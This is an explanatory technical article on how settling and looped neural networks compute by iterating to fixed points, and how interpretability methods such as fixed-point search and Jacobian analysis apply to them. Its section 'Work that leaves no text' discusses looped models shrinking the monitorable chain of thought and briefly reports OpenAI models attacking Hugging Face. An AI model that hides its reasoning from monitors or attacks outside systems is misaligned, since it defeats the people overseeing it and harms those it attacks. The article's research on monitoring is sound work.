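# Interpreting AI systems that reach their output by iterative settling

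## How a settling network works, and what interpretability tools assume

Most neural networks in use today, including the transformers behind chatbots, compute their output in a single pass through a stack of layers. Each layer runs once, transforming the numbers it receives and passing the result to the next, and the last layer produces the answer. A settling network instead applies one rule repeatedly to an internal vector of numbers until the vector stops changing or the network reaches a step limit. An output layer then turns the vector into an answer.

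Interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights and internal activity how it produces its behaviour. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) set a practical standard for success in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*: someone understands a network's decision-making when they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another goal such as controlling it. Researchers built most current tools on networks that run each layer once, and the review lists extending interpretability to more model families as an open problem. Settling networks are a hard case, and they have been prominent since September 2026 because of reports that a leading commercial model contains a loop.

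### From a stack of layers to one repeated rule

A transformer cuts its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token. Every layer first moves information between tokens, a step called attention, and then transforms each token's vector separately. Write $z$ for all of these vectors together and $x$ for the input. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, describe a stack of $L$ layers as

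$$z^{[i+1]} = f^{[i]}(z^{[i]};\, x), \qquad i = 0, 1, \dots, L-1.$$

The superscript on $f$ carries the important information here. Layer 3 has its own weights, layer 4 has others, and training can give them quite different jobs. Remove the superscript and the result is a settling network:

$$z(t+1) = f(z(t),\, x).$$

The function $f$ is now the update map, one application of it is a pass, and $z$ is the state that the network carries from pass to pass. The update map may contain several layers, but the same layers run in every pass. The input $x$ usually enters at every pass, so the state continues to depend on it.

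Several networks with identical weights in every layer had already performed well when Bai and colleagues wrote, and they asked what happens as the number of passes grows without limit. For the update maps they tried, each further pass changed the state less than the one before, and the state approached a value that the update map returns unchanged:

$$z^* = f(z^*,\, x).$$

This is a fixed point. The size of the change over one pass, $\lVert z(t+1) - z(t) \rVert$, is the residual, and it is the usual gauge of whether a network has settled. (It has nothing to do with the "residual connections" inside transformers.)

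### A settling network with one number in it

A state consisting of a single number already shows most of what can happen. Let the update map be

$$z \;\mapsto\; \tanh(2z + x),$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Set $x = 0$ and start at $z = 0.1$. Successive passes give 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85, 0.94, 0.954, 0.957, and the state then stays close to 0.96. A start at −0.1 leads by the mirror-image route to −0.96. A start at exactly 0 goes nowhere, since $\tanh(0) = 0$.

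The three fixed points differ in stability. The slope of the update map at a fixed point is the factor by which one pass multiplies a small disturbance. This slope is $2(1 - z^2)$, which is about 0.17 at ±0.96 and 2 at 0. The outer two points are stable because each pass removes about five sixths of a small disturbance, while the middle one is unstable because each pass doubles it. A real run always contains some rounding error or noise, so it will practically never rest at 0.

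An attractor is a set of states towards which nearby states move. The simplest kind is a stable fixed point, but an attractor can also be a cycle. If the 2 in the update map becomes −2, the state ends up jumping between +0.96 and −0.96 for ever, and the residual never falls. The starting states that end at a given attractor form its basin of attraction. With the original 2 and $x = 0$, every positive start belongs to the basin of +0.96 and every negative start to that of −0.96, so the unstable point at 0 marks the border between the two basins.

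Changing the input $x$ moves the stable points and the border between them. At $x = 0.2$ the stable points are near +0.97 and −0.93, and the border is at about −0.20. Above $x \approx 0.53$ the lower stable point and the border meet and vanish, and every start leads to the same positive value. The unit is then path independent, meaning that its final state depends only on the input. Below that threshold the final state also depends on the starting point, which can produce errors. If the right answer to $x = 0.2$ is "positive", a run that starts at −0.5 will still settle at −0.93, with an arbitrarily small residual. A fixed point like this one, whose decoded output is wrong, is called a spurious fixed point.

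For a state of thousands of numbers, the slope becomes a matrix called the Jacobian, $J$. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the derivative of the $i$-th output of the update map with respect to the $j$-th number in the state. Near a fixed point, a small disturbance $\delta$ becomes approximately $J\delta$ after one pass and $J^n\delta$ after $n$ passes. The spectral radius of $J$ is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. Small disturbances eventually fade if the spectral radius is below 1, and grow in at least one direction if it is above 1. The single unit has a one-by-one Jacobian, so its spectral radius is the absolute value of its slope.

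### Three families

Looped transformers and deep equilibrium models are the closest relatives of ordinary language models. A looped transformer applies the same block of layers a set number of times and reads off whatever state results. Huginn, an open research language model from 2025, and Ouro, from ByteDance, belong here. So, more loosely, do the Hierarchical Reasoning Model and the Tiny Recursive Model, two small networks that attack puzzles such as Sudoku by revising an internal state many times. A deep equilibrium model goes a step further and makes the fixed point itself the output:

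$$z^* = f(z^*,\, x), \qquad y = z^*.$$

This equation defines the output but doesn't specify how to find it. One can iterate $f$ until the residual drops below a tolerance. Bai and colleagues instead used Broyden's method, a numerical equation solver that normally needs fewer steps, and trained the network by differentiating through the solution rather than through the steps. According to *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025), if the update map multiplies the distance between any two states by at most some fixed factor below 1, there is exactly one fixed point and iteration reaches it from any starting state. The tanh unit at $x = 0$ does not meet this condition, because its slope at 0 is 2.

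On WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, McCallum and colleagues' 94-million-parameter equilibrium model reached a perplexity of 23.2 (lower means better prediction), against 24.1 for an 18-layer transformer with 110 million parameters. The equilibrium model's perplexity fell from 27.3 with 2 evaluations of the update map to 24.6 with 4 and 23.4 with 8, and had nearly levelled off by 12. Both models are small by current standards, but the equilibrium design did not make predictions less accurate.

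Energy-based models assign a single number, the energy $E$, to each candidate state, and find their output by moving downhill:

$$z(t+1) = z(t) - \eta\,\nabla_z E(z(t),\, x),$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, describe learning in such models as sculpting a landscape until its valleys lie at the desired solutions. Their standard example is the Hopfield network, which stores patterns (letters drawn in pixels, for instance) as valley floors and recovers one of them from a nearby starting state. The landscape may also contain valleys that nobody wanted, which the literature calls spurious attractors. Energy-Based Transformers apply the idea to modern architectures: the network scores a candidate prediction, and gradient steps improve the candidate. Not every settling network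 has an energy. A Hopfield network with symmetric connections does, but with asymmetric connections an energy function may not exist.

Predictive coding networks come from neuroscience. Each layer $\ell$ has activities $a^\ell$, its neighbour supplies a prediction $\mu^\ell$ of them, and the activities change so as to shrink the sum of squared prediction errors. In the notation of van Zwol, Jefferson and van den Broek (2024), in *Predictive Coding Networks and Inference Learning*:

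$$\Delta a^\ell = -\gamma\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial a^\ell}, \qquad E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_\ell (a^\ell - \mu^\ell)^2,$$

where $\gamma$ is again a step size. Formally this is one more energy, but a catch makes the family worth keeping apart. If predictions run from the data towards the label, then at test time, with the label left free, an ordinary forward sweep sets every activity equal to its prediction and brings the energy to zero at once. As van Zwol and colleagues stress, this type of predictive coding network is equivalent to a feedforward network when in use, and it settles only during training. For that type there is no new interpretability problem at test time. Networks whose predictions run towards the data generally do have to settle.

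### What the standard tools take for granted

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: break it into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. Researchers who study settling networks do much of this work with five tools, each of which depends on some feature of the one-sweep design.

- A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen fact from a network's activations, for example whether a sentence is in the past tense. The researcher picks a layer and assumes that activations there mean the same thing from one input to the next. Even on ordinary networks, Sharkey and colleagues note, probes detect correlations and not causes.
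- The logit lens applies the network's own output layer to an intermediate state, to see what the network would answer if it stopped there. It presupposes that intermediate states use the same coordinates as the final one.
- Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another to test whether it causes a behaviour. The experimenter has to name a site, such as layer 12 at the last token, that marks the same stage of the work in both runs, and has to assume that the effects travel only to later layers.
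- A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Its appeal is that single neurons often seem to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers typically train one dictionary per layer and trust it on activations that resemble the training data.
- Reading circuits from weights means following the connections between components until the algorithm becomes clear. Researchers did this with a small transformer that adds numbers in modular (clock-face) arithmetic, and found that it had learned a method based on Fourier transforms. The approach is easiest when each component acts once, so that the circuit is a diagram without loops.

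In all five, a label such as "layer 12" identifies both a particular set of weights and a moment in the computation. Researchers never have to separate the two in an ordinary transformer. In a settling network, the same weights act at every moment, so researchers have to specify both.

### Why the tools should transfer, and what the argument misses

The case for optimism is that running a block of $L$ layers for $K$ passes is equivalent to running a feedforward network of depth $K \times L$ in which layers $L$ apart share the same weights. For example, a four-layer block that runs eight times is equivalent to a 32-layer network whose layers 1, 5, 9 and so on are identical. Researchers can therefore record, decode or overwrite anything in it that they could in any other 32-layer transformer.

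The argument is correct, and its converse also holds. Bai and colleagues prove that a weight-tied network of the same depth, with only a linear increase in width, can represent any deep network. In their construction, which McCallum and colleagues summarise, the state concatenates the hidden states of all the original layers, with one slot per layer. Each pass updates every slot from the slot below it. The first slot is correct after the first pass, the second after the second pass, and once every slot is correct, further passes change nothing. An ordinary network rewritten in this way is therefore a settling network with a single fixed point, and all the eigenvalues of its Jacobian are zero because no slot influences itself, even indirectly. So repeating one rule does not by itself make a network hard to interpret. Any difficulty comes from how trained settling networks use feedback from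 the state to itself, and from how people run them.

In a 32-layer transformer, a researcher can delete an attention head (one of the parallel units that move information between tokens) in layer 9 and leave layer 13 alone. In the looped version, those two layers share the same weights, so editing the head's weights changes all eight passes. The head may also do different jobs on different passes because it receives different states, and a single description of its role would then be wrong for some passes. Because the block has to accept its own output as input, there is some reason to hope that states from different passes share one format and that a lens or dictionary fitted to one pass will work on others, but this needs to be tested.

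Unrolling turns feedback into ordinary forward connections between copies, but the unrolled network shows only one path, from one start, for $K$ passes. It does not show where the neighbouring states would have gone. If the tanh unit is moved from 0.96 down to 0.86, two passes later it is back within 0.004 of where it was. If it is moved to −0.01, it ends at −0.96. An experimenter who tried only the smaller push would wrongly conclude that the state at that pass hardly matters to the output. The smaller push leaves the state in the same basin, while the larger one moves it into another. Basins are a property of the update map, and no single run shows them.

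A settling network's depth can vary with the input. A network that stops when its residual is small may need five passes for one input and fifty for another, so pass 5 can be the end of one run and an early step in the other. Probes and patches that line up runs by pass number would then compare states at different stages of settling. If a network instead stops at a step limit, its output may come from a state that was still changing.

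The unrolling argument fails most clearly for models that use a solver. A deep equilibrium model has no fixed sequence of passes. Broyden's method computes each new state from the current mismatch $f(z, x) - z$ and an approximate inverse Jacobian that it updates as it runs, so the intermediate states depend as much on the numerical method as on the trained weights. Bai and colleagues say a distinguishing feature of their design is that the output does not depend on the choice of solver. That holds when there is only one fixed point to find. When there are several, as in the tanh unit at $x = 0$, two methods can reach different answers from the same update map, input and starting state. Starting from 0.1, plain iteration climbs to 0.96, while Newton's method, which Broyden's method approximates, steps to −0.006 and then converges on 0, an unstable fixed point that plain iteration moves away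 from. McCallum and colleagues instead treat the finite sequence of steps that the computer runs as the model. On that view the unrolling argument applies again, but to a network that includes the solver. (Their network carries two coupled states, where the original design has one.) Someone interpreting an equilibrium model has to decide whether they are explaining the fixed point or the sequence of steps used to compute it.

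### Work that leaves no text

Safety researchers have a more immediate reason to care. Today's reasoning models work through long problems by writing intermediate results as text and reading them back as input. Developers can monitor this text, called the chain of thought. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that looping affects how much a model has to write. Extra passes add depth, which lets the model carry a computation further before writing something down, so it needs fewer written intermediate results. Whatever happens between one token and the next stays in the state, which contains no words. Researchers call reasoning in that form "neuralese".

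Only one leading deployed model has drawn specific reports of looping, and the evidence is indirect. At the start of September 2026, days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that hides more of the model's thinking. An anonymous person with knowledge of the model's development told the publication that the technique was "recurrent depth", another name for a looped transformer. Kahn's *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses* (2026) said that OpenAI had used it in part of the architecture. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did not deny this. He promised more detail later and said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A week later, Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) still listed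 the matter among architecture rumours.

Pachocki's figure, a limit of twice GPT-4's depth, constrains how many times a model can loop through its layers. *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (吕, 2026), an article for Chinese business readers, explains depth in this sense as the longest chain of steps that a model must run one after another. In an ordinary transformer, this is roughly the number of layers. A model with 60 layers that runs the middle 20 layers four times has a depth of 120. The limit allows a loop of that sort but rules out one with hundreds of passes. It does not show how many passes there are, or whether the state comes close to a fixed point.

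OpenAI acknowledges in its safety overview that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The cause is disputed. According to Gizmodo, the OpenAI researcher Tomek Korbak attributes the drop to more intelligent models, not to changes in architecture. Raschka takes a similar view. According to a Chinese translation of his article, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it needs to write out less reasoning. Raschka points out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable for using fewer. This shows that chains of thought can shorten without looping, but it doesn't rule out that looping shortens them too.

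Several critics whom Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about other companies, which may copy the technique and extend it. In 吕's account, Buck Shlegeris, who heads the safety organisation Redwood Research, said it is unclear whether Astra's reasoning is much harder to monitor than that of earlier models, but that a large increase in the number of loops would make that kind of monitoring impossible. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network gave Kahn an example of what would be lost. When OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened. With a heavily looped model, more of that evidence would be in the state.

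## Finding fixed points and describing the behaviour around them

Recurrent networks had a wordless internal state before looped language models did. Those of the 2010s read text or signals one item at a time and carried a state vector from each step to the next, and researchers had the same trouble saying what the state did. *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012) proposed finding the states at which such a network stops or nearly stops changing, then describing the motion around them with linear algebra. The method and its best worked examples come from these networks, although they are not settling networks in the strict sense because they receive a new input at every step.

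### The search

Running a network until it comes to rest finds only its attractors. Sussillo and Barak also wanted the saddles, which are fixed points that pull the state in along most directions and push it away along a few. Saddles often lie on the border between two basins. To catch both kinds, they looked for minima of a single number. For a network that updates in discrete steps, it is

$$q(z) = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert z - f(z, x)\rVert^2,$$

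where $N$ is the number of entries in the state. This is the squared residual divided by $N$, and it is zero at every fixed point, stable or not. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the trained network on ordinary inputs and sample states that it visits.
2. From each sampled state, hold $x$ and the weights constant and adjust $z$ by gradient descent to lower $q$.
3. Keep the end points where $q$ is practically zero as fixed points, and those where it is merely small as slow points.
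4. Compute the Jacobian at each point, with its eigenvalues and eigenvectors.

Lowering $q$ and running the network can lead to different fixed points. For the tanh unit, $z \mapsto \tanh(2z + x)$, at $x = 0$, running the network from 0.1 leads to the stable point at 0.96, while lowering $q$ from there leads to the unstable point at 0. When $x$ rises to 0.55, the lower stable point and the unstable point have just disappeared. A run from −1 still needs 26 passes to become positive, because the state moves by less than 0.01 per pass around −0.7. In that region $q$ has a minimum of about 0.00007. Sussillo and Barak call such a place the ghost of a fixed point.

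Sussillo and Barak tried the search on a 1,000-unit network that remembers three bits. Input pulses can set each bit to +1 or −1. Starting from 600 states, they found 26 fixed points. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious use. To check whether the saddles mattered, they took one transition between memories and gradually raised the strength of the pulse from 0 to 1. The trajectories passed closer to a saddle as the pulse grew stronger, until the state crossed over to the new memory.

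### Reading the Jacobian

Let $\delta$ be the state's displacement from a fixed point, $\Delta x$ a change in the input, and $J_x$ the matrix of derivatives of the update map with respect to the input. Then

$$\delta(t+1) \approx J\,\delta(t) + J_x\,\Delta x.$$

Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ of $J$ corresponds to one pattern of activity, or mode, that each step multiplies by $\lambda$. The mode's time constant, $\tau = 1/\lvert \ln\lvert\lambda\rvert \rvert$, is the number of steps in which it shrinks or grows by a factor of about 2.7. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives 1.4 steps, so the pattern fades almost at once. An eigenvalue of 0.999 gives about 1,000 steps, so the pattern lasts long enough to serve as a memory. If $\lvert\lambda\rvert$ is above 1, the pattern grows, and a pair of complex eigenvalues makes the state rotate. Sussillo and Barak trained a 200-unit network to produce sine waves at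 51 frequencies. The rotation speeds they read from the eigenvalues agreed well with the target frequencies, even though the state circled far from the fixed points.

The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies this linear picture. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) explain in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* that a nonlinear system near a hyperbolic fixed point behaves qualitatively like its linearisation. A fixed point is hyperbolic if no eigenvalue has an absolute value of exactly 1. If one does, the terms left out of the linearisation can determine the behaviour. For example, the maps $z \mapsto z - z^3$ and $z \mapsto z + z^3$ both have slope 1 at 0, but the state moves slowly towards 0 under the first and away from it under the second. A perfect memory has an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so the theorem does not apply at the points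 that interest researchers most. Smith and colleagues say that this has not seemed to be a major problem in practice.

The linear approximation needs a further condition at slow points, because the state drifts there even without a disturbance. Sussillo and Barak require the linear term to be larger than both the drift and the quadratic term, so the approximation holds only for disturbances that are neither too small nor too large.

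Eigenvalues also describe only the long run. Buehlmaier (2026), in *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, gives the example

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 5 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A system can have two eigenvalues of 0.9, so that every disturbance eventually dies out, and still enlarge a disturbance about fivefold in a single step. Buehlmaier found the same combination of early growth and eventual decay in small looped transformers with random weights. When each pass kept the same fraction of every entry of the old state, all the fixed points were stable, yet at each one some disturbance could grow in the first pass.

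### A line that adds up evidence

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019), Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues applied the method to networks that judge whether a review is positive or negative. They trained a plain recurrent network and three architectures with gates that control what the state keeps (LSTM, GRU and UGRNN). Their datasets were 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 Yelp reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. In their main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp, the activity of single units looked inscrutable, but two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in the state.

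With the input set to zero, the search found about 500 points per architecture with $q$ below $10^{-8}$, so a typical entry of the state moves by less than 0.0001 per step. The points lay along a curve that ran in the direction that the output layer reads. The state returns quickly to the curve from either side but hardly moves along it. Such a row of near-fixed points is a line attractor, and the position along it can store a number, in this case a running balance of positive and negative evidence. "Delicious" pushes the state one way along the line, "mediocre" pushes it the other way, and neutral words barely move it.

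The eigenvalues fit this account. The slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while the average Yelp review has about 175 words. So only a few modes can retain anything from the start of a review. In the linear picture, a word $x$ that arrives $k$ steps before the end contributes

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\, r_a\,(\ell_a^\top J_x\, x)$$

to the final state. The left eigenvector $\ell_a$ determines how much of the word enters mode $a$, and the right eigenvector $r_a$ is the direction in which the network stores it. For the slowest mode, positive and negative words entered with opposite signs, and $r_a$ pointed along the line.

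This description is a poor substitute for the network. Predicting one step ahead from the nearest fixed point gave an error of around 10%. The errors built up over many steps, and the linearised LSTM classified reviews much less accurately than the original. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also trained a linear model from scratch, which was only around 3% worse than the LSTM, so the problem seems to be the approximation rather than linearity itself.

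The account of what the networks do is better supported. If they mostly count good and bad words, a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, should do nearly as well. On Yelp, this classifier scored 93.4%, against 95.1% for the LSTM and 95.8% for the GRU. On IMDB, it beat all four networks.

### Words that change how the next word counts

Counting positive and negative words gives the wrong reading of "not bad". The gated networks evidently did more than count, since their accuracy fell by about 4% when the words of each review were shuffled. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, looked for the missing mechanism in a GRU trained on Yelp reviews. They reasoned that a word such as "not" must change how the network responds to the words after it, so $J_x$ just after "not" should differ from $J_x$ on the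 line. They computed this difference for each of the 10,000 most common words. It was small for most words but large for "not", "never", "very" and "definitely".

These words push the state off the line attractor, into a region where later words have different effects, and the state returns to the line over 5 to 10 steps. Two directions accounted for 96% of the variation in these deflections, with average time constants of 2.6 and 4.3 words. The deflections had not shown up in the two main directions of overall activity. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the deflections from the state at every step, the network could no longer handle context but still added up evidence. The network's starting state also lies far off the line, which gives extra weight to the first words of a review.

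They then used what they had learned to extend the bag-of-words model, adding temporary effects for modifier words and for the beginning and end of a review. The new model scored 95.6% on Yelp, compared with 93.6% for plain counting and 95.8% for the GRU, so it closed about 90% of the gap between the two. This is better evidence of understanding than a small one-step error, because the simple model has to do the whole task by itself. Building the new model also required analysing the GRU's behaviour away from the fixed points.

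### Learning where to linearise

The search returns a list of points but does not show which one to use for a given state. Smith and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the expansion network, to map any state to a nearby fixed or slow point. A switching linear system linearises the dynamics around that point, takes one step, gets a new point and repeats. They trained all the parts together with the recurrent network, using penalties that keep the chosen points nearly at rest and the linear trajectory close to the real one. On a three-bit memory task and a task of adding up one of two noisy signals, the linear system had less error over whole trials than the standard method had when predicting a single step.

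The joint training can change the network under study. An ordinary network solved the three-bit task with stable points and saddles between them. The jointly trained one instead used eight points with eigenvalues close to 1, even when joint training started from an ordinary network's trained weights. The fixed points stayed much the same on the signal task and in a model of recordings from a monkey's motor system. The method may therefore be good for building a more readable network, but it is risky for auditing an existing one.

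### When the input stays the same

In a network that processes a sentence word by word, each word applies a different update map to the state. Setting the input to zero shows where the state would settle if the words stopped, but a real sentence may end well before the state gets there. In *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2024) trained small networks to sort requests to a voice assistant into seven intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. Searching from more than 25,000 states, they found three attractors and four saddles in a 16-unit GRU. The final states of its sentences formed seven clusters, so at least four clusters have no attractor of their own. The output layer is therefore probably classifying states that would have kept changing if the network had kept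 running.

A settling network keeps the same input $x$, and therefore the same update map, for a whole run, so researchers no longer need an artificial zero input. However, they no longer have a single set of fixed points that applies to every input. In Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave network, each of the 51 constant inputs likewise produced its own fixed point, which did not exist under the others. In a looped language model, each prompt gives a new $x$ and therefore a new update map.

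For small changes in the input, differentiating $z^* = f(z^*, x)$ shows how a fixed point moves:

$$\Delta z^* \approx (I - J)^{-1} J_x\,\Delta x.$$

In a settling network, an eigenvalue near 1 means slow convergence, and usually also an answer that changes a lot when the input changes slightly, whereas in the sentiment networks it meant a long memory for earlier words. According to *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026), when the spectral radius is exactly 1, convergence is slower than exponential and the model is more likely to miss the fixed point during training.

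Stability also depends on how far the state moves on each pass. The map $z \mapsto \tanh(-2z)$, which never settles, has a slope of −2 at its fixed point 0. If each pass moves the state only halfway to its new value, the slope becomes −0.5 and the state settles at 0. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) proves more generally that, in looped transformers, enough damping of this kind stabilises a fixed point without moving it if every eigenvalue there has a real part below 1.

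### What the search can miss

Because $q$ can have many local minima, the search finds only the points that its starting states lead to. It will miss any attractor that no sampled run came near, though an unusual input might still reach it.

The researcher also chooses the threshold for $q$. Sussillo and Barak used $10^{-30}$ for the three-bit network, but accepted anything up to $10^{-4}$ in a network whose memory was a plane of slow points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used $10^{-8}$ and report similar results for several thresholds around it. A neuroscience paper, *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025), found about 1,000 slow points and examined the eigenvalues of the slowest 100. In the tanh unit at $x = 0.55$, the ghost near −0.7 passes a threshold of $10^{-4}$ but not one of $10^{-8}$.

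Fixed points can be found exactly in networks where every unit's response is made of straight pieces, such as ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. The units divide the state space into regions in which the update is linear. Solving a linear equation for each region gives one candidate, which is a true fixed point if it lies inside that region and a "virtual" one if it does not. With $N$ ReLU units there can be $2^N$ regions, but Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, prove that a connection matrix of rank $R$ leaves only about $N^R$ of them to check. For 100 units and rank 2, checking at most 5,051 regions instead of roughly $10^{30}$ is guaranteed to find every fixed point.

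When a network is not low-rank, researchers can use SCYFI, a search algorithm analysed in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023). It starts each new search from the virtual fixed points found in the previous one. *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) calls SCYFI a heuristic, but one that finds saddles as well as stable points without checking every region. Neither SCYFI nor the low-rank method transfers directly to a standard transformer, because its attention and normalisation steps are not piecewise linear.

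### Fixed points in looped transformers

Work on looped language models has so far mostly borrowed the definition of a fixed point and a test for reaching one from studies of recurrent networks, rather than the full search for fixed points. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counts a token in Huginn as converged when its vector changes by less than 2% per pass, a far looser standard than the recurrent-network studies used. Tokens converge at different passes, later ones sometimes before earlier ones, so part of a prompt can settle while the rest is still changing. According to *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026), once the whole looped block has reached a fixed point, every layer inside it has also reached one, though not necessarily the same one.

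The Jacobian's size makes its eigenvalues hard to compute. A prompt of 1,000 tokens, each represented by 4,000 numbers, has a state of 4 million numbers and a Jacobian with 16 trillion entries. Buehlmaier proves that if the tokens in a looped transformer attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, the eigenvalues of the whole Jacobian are those of each token's own block. It is then enough to analyse 1,000 matrices of 4,000 by 4,000. But the eigenvalues therefore don't reflect the direct influence of one token on another, which is much of what needs explaining in a language model.

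A more basic difficulty is that the answer may not be at the fixed point. Buehlmaier trained looped transformers with 32 numbers per token to carry a symbol across a gap, and restricted attention so that the symbol could move only one position per pass. Training used eight passes, and one model answered every test case correctly at that number. Its accuracy fell to 89% at nine passes and 42% at ten, and was at chance from twelve on. The model later settled at a fixed point more stable than before training (a spectral radius of about 0.72, against 0.84), but its output layer could not recover the answer there. A fixed-point analysis would have described that point correctly but missed the computation that produced the answer. Varying the number of passes between 7 and 16 during training kept accuracy high across that range, but not outside it.

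Even if the state at the fixed point still contains the answer, the Jacobian there does not show how the network found it. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) proves that once a looped transformer's state has stopped changing, the Jacobian is identical at every later pass, and skipping some of those passes leaves the output unchanged. In all 64 of the paper's pilot models, on inputs they solved, the state changed by less than 1% per pass over the final third of the run. Measurements from those passes largely repeat one another, so evidence of how the model reached the answer has to come from earlier passes.

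## What the layers of a looped language model do on each pass

A fixed point describes the update map as a whole. In a looped language model, that map is a stack of layers. To find a circuit in it, researchers need to know what each layer does and whether that changes between passes.

### The parts of the model

Huginn has the most common design. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, divided its eight layers into two opening layers $P$, a repeated block $R$ of four layers, and two closing layers $C$:

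$$e = P(x), \qquad z(t+1) = R(e,\, z(t)), \qquad \text{output} = C(z(T)).$$

The starting state $z(0)$ is random noise and $T$ is the number of passes. With 32 passes, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The first and last layers stay outside the loop because studies of ordinary language models found that they differ noticeably from the middle layers, which are largely interchangeable.

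The block receives the processed input $e$ again on every pass, which researchers call input injection. Geiping and colleagues compare this to gradient descent on a function that depends on some data, where every step needs the data, not just the first. Without injection, the update map is the same for every prompt, and the prompt only determines where the run starts. If such a network were path independent, it would give the same answer to every prompt of a given length. To be useful, a network without injection must either have many attractors or stop before it settles.

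In *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) loop Ouro's entire stack of layers, with no separate opening or closing layers. Ouro has no input injection, meaning that the embedded prompt is the starting state and is not added again on later passes. During training, they apply the output layer after every pass and score each prediction.

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues compared Huginn and Ouro with two other models in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. One is a "retrofitted" Llama, an ordinary model that other researchers had converted into a looped one. The other is Parcae, which Prairie, Novack and colleagues designed to stop the state from growing out of control during training (*Parcae*, 2026).

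| Model | Opening / repeated / closing layers | Input injection | Typical passes in training | State over 128 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 2 / 4 / 2 | yes | 32 | settles |
| Retrofitted Llama | 4 / 6 / 4 | yes | 32 | settles |
| Parcae 770M | 6 / 6 / 6 | yes | 8 | settles |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0 / 24 / 0 | no | 4 | drifts |

### A fixed point for every layer

Call the layers of the repeated block $B_1, \dots, B_k$, and suppose the block as a whole has reached a fixed point:

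$$B_k(\cdots B_2(B_1(z^*))) = z^*.$$

Apply $B_1$ to both sides and write $y = B_1(z^*)$. The result is

$$B_1(B_k(\cdots B_2(y))) = y.$$

So the state just after layer 1 also returns to the same value after one pass through the loop. The same reasoning gives a fixed point for the state after each later layer.

To see how the layers' fixed points can differ, take a block with two layers, where the first halves a number and the second adds 3. From any start, the number at the end of each pass approaches 6 and the number between the layers approaches 3. The settled network then goes 6, 3, 6, 3 for ever. Neither layer leaves its input unchanged, and a researcher who compared neighbouring layers would never see the network settle. The comparison has to be between the same layer on successive passes. (Stability is the same all the way round the cycle. The Jacobians at its different points are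 products of the same matrices in rotated order, so they have the same eigenvalues.)

Attention has to settle along with the state. A layer computes its attention pattern $S$ from the state $X$ that enters it, using weights that stay the same from pass to pass. Blayney and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert S_t - S_{t-1} \rVert \;\le\; \frac{b\,\kappa}{\sqrt{d}}\, \lVert X_t - X_{t-1} \rVert,$$

where $b$ is an upper limit on the size of $X$, $\kappa$ measures the size of the attention weights and $d$ is the width of an attention head. (This uses a known limit on how sharply the softmax function, which turns attention scores into shares, can respond.) Once the state stops changing, the right-hand side is zero and the attention pattern repeats exactly. The converse does not hold. Over eight passes Ouro's attention patterns were very similar from one pass to the next, although its state never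 reached a fixed point.

### Which models settle

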